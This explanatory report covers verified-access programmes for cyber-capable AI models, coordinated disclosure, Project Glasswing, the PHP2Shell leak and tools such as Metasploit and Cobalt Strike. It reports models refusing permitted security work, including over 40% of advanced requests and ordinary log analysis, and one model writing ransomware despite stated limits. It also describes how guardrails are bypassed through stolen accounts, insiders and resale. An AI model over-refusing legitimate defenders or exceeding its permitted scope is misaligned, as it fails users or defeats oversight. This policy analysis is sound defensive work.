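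Anthropic says it may deny an organisation access to a tier if the organisation's main business isn't defence or if Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

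### Google's Fairwind Program

Google gave vetted defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, in September. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google offers them the model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program.

How much more Fairwind lets users do depends on which guardrails Google removes. If Google only switches off classifiers, as OpenAI does in Daybreak Blue, the model might still refuse most requests for advanced attack work because of its training. If the model doesn't refuse those requests, Fairwind is closer to Daybreak Red, and Google has to rely on choosing its users well and monitoring what they do.

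### Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and resale

OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps only with the first. For the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on customers' promises and on monitoring.

#### Stolen accounts

Even a few stolen accounts could cancel out the benefit of verification. Suppose a programme has 10,000 equally active accounts, all belonging to honest users. If attackers take over ten of them and use them only for attacks, one request in 1,000 is malicious. That is the same share assumed earlier for a service open to everyone, and these attackers face looser guardrails.

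Hardware keys and expiring API keys make such thefts harder. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, so a stolen key alone isn't enough. These measures don't help much if the attacker controls the computer of an employee who has already logged in. Limiting a model to a few partners hasn't always kept others out. *Openai daybreak security ai*, a news report from May, mentions that at least a few unauthorised parties had got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then sharing only privately.

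#### Dishonest insiders

A hardware key doesn't stop its owner from misusing the assistant. At larger customers, administrators choose which employees get access, so a provider that knows the company well may still know almost nothing about the person using the assistant. An employee of a security firm could use the same access to run a legitimate penetration test and to attack somebody else's network.

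*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares programmes like Anthropic's to the checks banks must make on their customers. A bank confirms the customer's identity, works out what their normal activity looks like and looks more closely at risky customers. Sellers of attack tools such as Cobalt Strike have also vetted their buyers.

The comparison with normal activity should work well for a hospital, where writing exploits would be unusual, but it works badly for a penetration testing firm, whose normal activity is attacking computers. Misuse is therefore hardest to spot among the customers who get the loosest guardrails. To distinguish the afternoon's attack from the firm's legitimate work, the provider would have to know which networks the firm's clients own.

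#### Resale

An approved customer could also pass its access to people the provider has never checked. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into anything outsiders use, but makes exceptions for partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may put the models into their security products and services.

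Anthropic is stricter. An approved company may apply to offer a managed service, in which its own staff run the model on a customer's systems and give the customer only a finished result, such as a report or repaired code. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves, such as a scanner, even if all the customer can do is start it.

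Barring customers from prompting the model themselves is a clear rule, and it prevents the most obvious form of resale. OpenAI's arrangement can reach many small companies that would never apply to an AI developer directly, but OpenAI presumably has to rely on its partners to notice malicious customers.

Anthropic's rule is a burden for penetration testing firms because their main business is testing customers' systems, and they need a second approval to use the model for that. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it.

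### Defenders who don't qualify

Freelance penetration testers, the group most inconvenienced by the public models' guardrails, can't apply for either Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals, but it doesn't take applications for them.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is practical and gives large companies a useful head start. But these companies depend on small open-source projects whose independent maintainers have no security budget. O'Shei expects automated tools for finding flaws to be used on these projects.

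Maintainers can still apply as individuals for Blue or Defense Access. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but doesn't guarantee them funding or access.

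Part of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so it may cost OpenAI much less than that. It still substantially addresses the complaint that only rich companies get help. It does less about maintainers' shortage of time, because someone still has to check and fix each reported flaw.

Foreign defenders' access depends on where they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI tells people in excluded regions that it can't approve them under its current requirements. In September, OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to defend civilian infrastructure, working through the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. A hospital in an excluded region probably can't get the kind of arrangement offered to a wartime government friendly with the United States.

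Anthropic's concern that a government might force a customer to hand over access is reasonable, but it counts against honest organisations because of where they are based, which they can't change. The hospital may need the help more than most if its country's government is no better at protecting it from criminals.

Even defenders who qualify may get access too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and access to Mythos through other companies' cloud services takes about five more. Hugging Face published its first findings three days after it cut off its intruder. An organisation that applies only after it discovers a break-in may have to do most of the investigation without the model. Small organisations without a security team are the least likely to think of applying beforehand.

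### What approved users report

The security tester who wrote about Anthropic's programme in April triggered the guardrails while asking Claude Code about new configuration options in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved the tester a few days later. Its confirmation said the approval covered dual-use work but not tasks such as writing ransomware. Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote ransomware, and the tester concluded that neither the vetting nor the remaining limits were very robust.

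This is one person's experience, from before Anthropic introduced the three tiers. Cisco Talos later had the opposite problem in a test with an approved account, when guardrails kept Fable from examining ordinary logs. The cases involve different models, and that may fully explain the difference. Still, they show that users could predict little from their membership in the programme about what a given model would do for them.

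OpenAI's customers met similar obstacles. The company acknowledged that security researchers had encountered persistent refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had built for vetted professionals. In OpenAI's own test, the model refused more than 40% of the advanced requests.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, was much happier with GPT-5.6-Cyber. He said it took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this quotation for its own announcement, so it is unlikely to be a typical customer's view. Atkinson credits both better reasoning and fewer refusals, but his account doesn't show which mattered more.

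Approved users can still be blocked, sometimes because they are using the wrong workspace or forgot to switch Daybreak on, and sometimes by guardrails that OpenAI keeps in place even for Red customers. Users who think a block is mistaken can contact support, but support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

Verification also creates a new way to lose access. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. The users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. For somebody in the middle of an investigation, this could be worse than an occasional refusal, because stricter guardrails would apply to all their work.

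### The argument for differential access

The programmes put into practice an idea that researchers had set out the year before. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes "differential access", in which developers decide who gets an AI system's hacking abilities in a way that favours defence. It recommends that developers promote wide access to low-risk abilities, manage access as the risk rises, and eventually deny it by default. Even then, it recommends giving some defenders access so that they can prepare for attackers having similar abilities.

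Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, from the same year, starts from the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. A developer that is strict with unverified users and lenient with verified ones could reduce both, if verification keeps most attackers out of the verified group.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) compares offensive AI to penetration testing, which defenders have long accepted, and criticizes most AI developers for avoiding anything offensive. That was a fair description of many developers when the paper came out in February, but OpenAI has since trained two models specifically to develop exploits.

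According to The Next Web, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter against the US government's restrictions on Fable 5. They argued that the restrictions took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* bases its case on a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Defenders who get the models during this period can find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

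This is also the best answer to O'Shei's objection. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have joined Daybreak. A few approved defenders can therefore protect a very large number of people, as long as they work on widely used software. The argument is much weaker for an obscure program that no approved defender examines, or for a hospital device that nobody updates. Attackers who later get an equally good model will still find those flaws.

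OpenAI's bet seems at least partly testable. The Next Web calls it reasonable but unfalsifiable, because nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment. But outsiders could count how many of the flaws reported by verified defenders are repaired before an open-weight model of similar ability appears. They would need OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to publish figures on how often verified accounts are misused.

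## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and early access for defenders

OpenAI argues that verified access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers find them. Security researchers have long applied the same reasoning to individual flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. AI developers now follow this procedure for flaws their models find. In April 2026, Anthropic took a similar approach with a whole model, giving selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview before releasing anything comparable to the public.

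### From a private report to publication

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has helped people disclose flaws since 1988, publishes the *CERT Guide to CVD*. An earlier edition, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), describes a process that runs from discovery and reporting through validation and repair to public announcement and deployment.

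Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program hospitals use to view X-rays. The researcher sends the vendor, the company that makes the program, enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how urgent it is, and writes and tests a fix. During this time, called the embargo, only the people preparing the fix are supposed to know about the flaw. If other products contain the same code, their makers may have to join the embargo too. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with a public notice, and the researcher can publish the details. If the vendor misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway. Hospitals are protected from the flaw only once they have installed the fix.

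The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish notices, and its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate and fix vulnerabilities in between. Open-source projects often have no security department for this work. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to set up a way to receive reports, a private place to develop patches and a list of people who get advance notice.

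Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Vendors used to ask researchers to keep quiet about a vulnerability until a fix was ready, which gave the vendors little reason to hurry. Supporters of full disclosure responded by publishing everything at once, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. This forced vendors to act and let users protect themselves, but attackers read the same lists. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers report the vulnerability privately and set a deadline for publishing it, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix and a reason to finish it promptly.

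Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days to give users time to install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. He hoped this would bring repaired components sooner to the products that use them. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change. Such a notice does tell attackers which product to examine. The 90-day deadline still applied in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

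### Why a deadline helps

The economic analysis of these deadlines comes largely from *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008). In the paper's model, a public-spirited planner sets the length of the embargo and a vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society, because users bear much of the damage from attacks.

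In a simplified model with invented figures, fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor *K*/*t*, so a faster fix costs more. While the flaw is secret, users still lose *a* dollars per day to attackers who find it independently, and the vendor bears a share *s* of that loss.

vendor's cost = K/t + s × a × t

The vendor's cheapest choice is t = √(K / (s × a)). The best choice, if we count all the users' losses, is t = √(K / a). If K is $3.6 million, a is $1,000 and s is a quarter, the vendor takes 120 days, although 60 days would be best.

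Now suppose the finder will publish on day 60, and that publishing will raise users' losses to $20,000 a day until there is a fix. Each day past the deadline would then cost the vendor $5,000 and save only about $1,000 in development, so the vendor finishes the fix on day 60. If the threat works, the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw.

The threat of disclosure backfires if the vendor can't go faster. An overworked volunteer who needs 120 days to write a fix will still need 120 days under a 60-day deadline, and users will lose an extra $19,000 a day for the last 60 days, or $1.14 million. Releasing a fix doesn't end the losses immediately, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

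Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer embargo doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the planner can set a shorter deadline, but that can leave users without a workaround worse off.

If AI helps attackers find secret flaws more easily, a rises and the best deadline gets shorter. But if AI also leads to maintainers receiving many reports at once, each fix takes longer or costs more, so K rises and the best deadline gets longer. In the simplified version, if both a and K quadruple, the best deadline stays at 60 days.

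### Applying disclosure rules to a model

Disclosure works well when somebody can write a fix, the finder knows who that is, and users install the fix. Its value also depends on whether other people would probably find the flaw anyway, because if nobody else ever would, keeping it secret would be safer than publishing it.

Releasing a model makes the first three harder to satisfy. Most of the flaws it finds have a fix, but no patch can remove its ability to find more. A developer that hosts the model can tighten its guardrails or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but can do neither for weights that people have already downloaded.

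A company about to release a model also has no single vendor to notify. In ordinary disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, can report it to the PHP team. The company can't contact everyone whose software the model might break, partly because nobody knows what it will find until someone tries it on their code. Some old programs no longer have a maintainer to contact.

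Even when maintainers produce fixes, users may struggle to install them all. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A hospital that has to test updates before installing them on medical equipment may not be able to test five times as many.

Different parties are now more likely to find the same flaw independently. The AI model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Keeping quiet about these flaws would probably have been fairly safe ten years ago, but it is much riskier when several companies have models that can find them. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a game-theoretic paper, finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers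 can search for unknown flaws with little effort. By that reasoning, AI strengthens the case for disclosing individual flaws.

AI doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for releasing the model. Releasing a powerful model without guardrails makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws, whereas a researcher who finds one flaw has almost no effect on how easily attackers can search for others.

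Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on factors such as whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same knowledge independently. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. Because the debate in AI had borrowed many of its ideas from computer security, they recommend learning from a wider range of fields.

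Security's norms arguably fit AI best when it is used for hacking, because software flaws can be patched. Mozilla can repair the flaws that a model finds in Firefox, but nobody can issue a patch that stops people from believing a faked recording of a relative's voice. This argument is strong for individual flaws but weaker for the model as a whole, because repairing several hundred flaws helps only if few remain or if defenders keep finding the next ones before attackers do.

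Another reply is that a decision to publish should take account of more than misuse. *Distillation of The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2022 summary, notes that the benefits of publishing and the norms the decision sets also matter. Anyone can read a published paper, but the developer of a hosted model can give defenders access months before anyone else. This answers part of Shevlane and Dafoe's worry, as long as the defenders can use the time.

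### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received Mythos Preview at launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

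This worked like an embargo, but it restricted access to the means of finding flaws rather than knowledge of a single flaw. For each flaw they found in other people's software, the partners still had to go through disclosure.

The company's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

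Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms did most of the checking of its serious findings, and about 91% of those checked by then were real flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched only 75. The count was low partly because many reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some patches released without public notice. But Anthropic also found that maintainers were overloaded, partly by poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked it to slow down.

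Companies fixing their own code did much better. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product based on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the work, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to go through the disclosure process. Many open-source maintainers therefore need other help more than they need a better model for finding flaws.

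#### The growing backlog

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
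| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week, so the backlog tripled even though the share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled.

By November, all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were well past the usual 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of the 967 may not be real flaws, because Anthropic sends many reports without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. Others may have been patched without Anthropic hearing of it. That probably still leaves several hundred real, unpatched flaws. A deadline is much less useful here, because publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws on schedule would mostly help attackers.

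Anthropic acknowledges that it knows of many confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the capacity. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

#### Doubts about the results

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, keeping Mythos from the public protected very little, because attackers could have used another model.

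The evidence against his view is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did best on two academic tests of exploit writing, and that it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla's tenfold increase was in flaws found, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Secrecy about details is normal during an embargo, but it makes the numbers hard to check. Anthropic partly solves this with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Anthropic publishes a hash of the details when it records a flaw, and the details themselves once the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check that it didn't write them later.

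The security company VulnCheck found in June that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had counted 88 with public notices. The ledger also omitted the one numbered flaw from the original announcement, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that was on Anthropic's public list by November. Glasswing's partners also could not share flaws publicly at first. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic dropped this restriction in May.

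#### Who was left out

The first partners were mostly large technology companies and the organisations behind widely used software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

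That is a sensible way to choose the first 200, but Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

Organisations outside the programme had about nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, less than the usual 90 days for a single flaw. The embargo partly continued after the release, because Fable 5 was supposed to block searches for flaws that other models would miss. But Anthropic lifted this limit for source code with Fable 5.1 in September, so any user can presumably find some of the thousands of unrepaired open-source flaws that the company had reported.

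The backlog was still growing, so Anthropic couldn't have waited for maintainers to clear it. In June, Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, waiting longer would have delayed legitimate users more than attackers.

### Hundreds of new flaws at once

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released only to approved customers, added to the maintainers' work in November. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use the exploits to take full control of it. In a July study, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for less than a fifth as many kernel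 flaws.

Mozilla can probably cope with 81 flaws. It has paid staff, it fixed 271 in one version earlier in the year, and Firefox normally updates itself.

A 90-day deadline is harder to meet for the kernel. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. At that rate, 588 flaws would take 1,176 weeks of repair time, so maintainers would need about 90 repairs under way at any moment to finish within 90 days. Two weeks may be too optimistic, because an average over flaws already patched leaves out the slow ones.

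The kernel has thousands of contributors, many of them employees of large companies, so 90 parallel repairs are conceivable. But a repair to the kernel's memory management needs someone who understands it, and few people do. The makers of phones, routers and servers must then put the repaired kernel into their products. This takes time, and an exploit for any of the 360 flaws that were already known would still work on every machine without the fix.

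Models can also help with repairs. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic includes a proposed patch with a report when it has one. A maintainer still has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else, which can take longer than writing it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure deadline for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

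The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers now find flaws much faster, but less so for maintainers who were already missing the old ones. To avoid overwhelming a project, Anthropic promises to agree on a pace before sending it large numbers of reports. This makes each deadline more realistic, but no deadline applies to the flaws Anthropic hasn't yet reported, and the maintainer doesn't know about them. An attacker with a similar model could find one in the meantime.

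### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers had known about one of the vulnerabilities for two years. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed it in 2024 while the team was fixing something else. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a practical way, so the team worked on clearer problems first. The team then couldn't agree on a fix. One option would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands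 of extensions by other developers. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

This delay is fairly good evidence that deadlines help, because the team had no outside deadline and its work stalled for months. But a deadline couldn't have removed the drawbacks of the three repairs or given the team more people.

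Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, describes how the security firm Calif used AI earlier in 2026 to help turn the PHP bugs into working exploits. Calif was one of the first firms to get free credits from OpenAI's grant programme for defenders in April, though that doesn't show which model it used on PHP. A bug that experts had set aside as impractical to exploit became an emergency within two years. Other projects presumably have similar bugs on their lists and may have to re-examine them each time models improve.

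Calif reported the flaws. The PHP Foundation then spent months preparing the fix with the largest web hosts, so that they could protect many sites before attackers learned about the flaws.

#### What leaked

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News. The post said the flaws were of maximum severity and affected versions as old as PHP 5. It gave no technical details and overstated the severity, which the PHP team rated 9.2 out of 10. A few hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

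The PHP forum post contained little more than what Project Zero now publishes on purpose about every flaw it reports. But Project Zero publishes its notices at the start of the process and doesn't describe a flaw as severe in them. Attackers could tell from the PHP post that a flaw in most of the world's websites was worth looking for immediately, and the maintainers hadn't yet released a fix.

The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, to 21 October. It didn't publish at once because the distributors that package PHP for Linux systems weren't ready, and many users would have had no easy way to install the fix. In the meantime, the EU's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider taking exposed applications off public networks. Arora, Telang and Xu's model includes this kind of workaround, but it is of little use to a shop that sells only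 through its website.

#### What happened next

Attackers could also have learned about the flaws without the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, three days before the forum post. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. The PHP team had reserved the right to release the fix early if it saw evidence of attacks, but that option is useful only if somebody recognises an attack in time.

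Arghire reports that attackers became much more active soon after the fix came out. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Whittaker found no wave of mass break-ins in October. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, had a more alarming headline, which described the exploit as ravaging servers in early November. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

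Limited harm doesn't settle that question, because the warnings may have prevented more. Whittaker credits the embargo, which largely held. The large hosts got their fixes early, and the technical details mostly stayed secret. He also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers with a better model would be less likely to find such flaws difficult.

Even operators who wanted to install the fix had difficulty. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether they had received it. The Foundation released fixes for four recent versions of PHP, but many servers run older ones.

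A third flaw followed within days. The Foundation announced it publicly but left the fix for a routine release, because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). That was probably the right decision, since another emergency release would have taken time from the people still dealing with the first one.

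In May, before the leak, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team for the wider PHP ecosystem, funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that Anthropic also supports. Whittaker reports that by October PHP was receiving more bug reports but had about the same number of contributors. The PHP Foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

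## Publicly released attack tools: SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time, but security researchers also publish whole programs that find or exploit flaws. An AI model for security work has more in common with these programs than with a single flaw. SATAN (released in 1995) and Metasploit (2003) were free to anyone, while the makers of Cobalt Strike (2012) have tried to choose their customers.

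### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, to let administrators check their own systems. The user entered the name of a computer or network. SATAN then contacted the services running there, such as file sharing, and listed the known weaknesses it found, with a tutorial on each. It did not break into the systems it checked, but its list was as useful to an attacker as to an administrator.

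Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced that they would release SATAN on 5 April 1995, and many people expected a wave of break-ins. The Independent quoted a prominent internet figure who thought Farmer "ought to be shot". Farmer replied that SATAN only provided information and that most people would use it properly.

Nobody checked who downloaded SATAN, so the main precaution was advance notice. The CERT Coordination Center examined a test version and described it in *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. Its Australian counterpart, AUSCERT, published *An overview of SATAN* (1995) the same day to dispel some of the speculation about the tool.

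The predicted wave of attacks did not follow SATAN's release. SATAN looked for well-known weaknesses, so it gave a competent intruder little that was new. It was also easy to detect because it contacted many services on a machine in quick succession. Within days of the release, a US government response team published Courtney, a free program that watched for this pattern and identified the computer responsible.

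SATAN caused some smaller problems. Early versions could reveal the password that protected the running program. Later versions fixed this. The CERT Coordination Center also passed on reports of modified copies and advised users to verify that their copy was authentic.

There is less evidence than one might expect that SATAN helped defenders. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 2,200 computers on the internet, many of them belonging to banks, newspapers and government bodies, and found serious weaknesses in nearly two thirds of the prominent ones. SATAN had been available to their administrators for free for the previous 20 months. Its release is therefore good evidence that releasing a tool people fear can be harmless, but weaker evidence that free tools make the internet safer.

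### Metasploit

Metasploit went further because it contains working exploits. HD Moore, an American security researcher, released it in 2003. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the code that runs once the exploit succeeds. A typical payload opens a command line on the target.

Before Metasploit, a tester who found an exploit online often had to repair it before using it, and couldn't be sure it was free of hidden malicious code. Moore's collection saved testers that work, but critics objected that it did the same for attackers and would let people use exploits they could never have written.

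Moore did not vet users, and the licence lets anyone copy and change the code. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the main version free. Metasploit now contains more than 2,000 exploits and is a standard part of a penetration tester's training.

Attackers also adopted Metasploit. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, a page in the ATT&CK catalogue, lists groups that have used public tools, including CopyKittens, which used Metasploit after breaking in. In 2011 the security researcher Joshua Corman joked that the power of a casual attacker grows at the rate of Metasploit. His serious point for defenders was that a company that can't withstand Metasploit can't withstand any attacker.

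Each Metasploit exploit targets a particular flaw and fails once that flaw is patched. A hospital can therefore run the exploit to check that its patch worked. Metasploit helps attackers most against organisations that are slow to patch, and Farmer's 1996 survey had suggested that there were many of these.

### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is for the stage after a break-in. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a computer inside the target's network and receives commands from a server that the tester controls. A company can use Cobalt Strike to find out whether its security staff would notice a patient intruder.

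Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, sells it only to customers it has vetted. Buyers must also follow usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Criminals got around the vetting by stealing older versions and disabling the licence checks, and these cracked copies spread.

Attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's public health service in 2021. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes how they moved from hospital to hospital for weeks, took over more than 80% of the IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware families that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. It had also seen groups acting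 for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

A 2020 count suggests that vetting buyers had achieved little. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control malware. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that Cobalt Strike, whose buyers were vetted, accounted for 1,441 of them, while Metasploit, which anyone could download, accounted for 1,122.

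Unlike Metasploit, Cobalt Strike is built around control servers, so a count of servers was likely to find more Cobalt Strike servers whether or not buyers were vetted. The number might have been even higher without vetting, but checking buyers clearly did not keep a popular tool out of criminal hands once copies were circulating.

#### The court order of 2023

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, who would take the servers offline and cut the criminals off from the computers they had infected.

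The three plaintiffs didn't know exactly who the criminals were. They based part of their case on copyright, because the cracked copies contained altered code belonging to Fortra and Microsoft. Nobody could make the same claim about Metasploit, since its licence permits copying. Selling Cobalt Strike under a restrictive licence therefore did eventually help, through a court case 11 years after its first release.

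Two years later, Fortra reported in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. Once detected, an unauthorised server now stayed up for an average of less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, police in several countries also flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them, or 86%.

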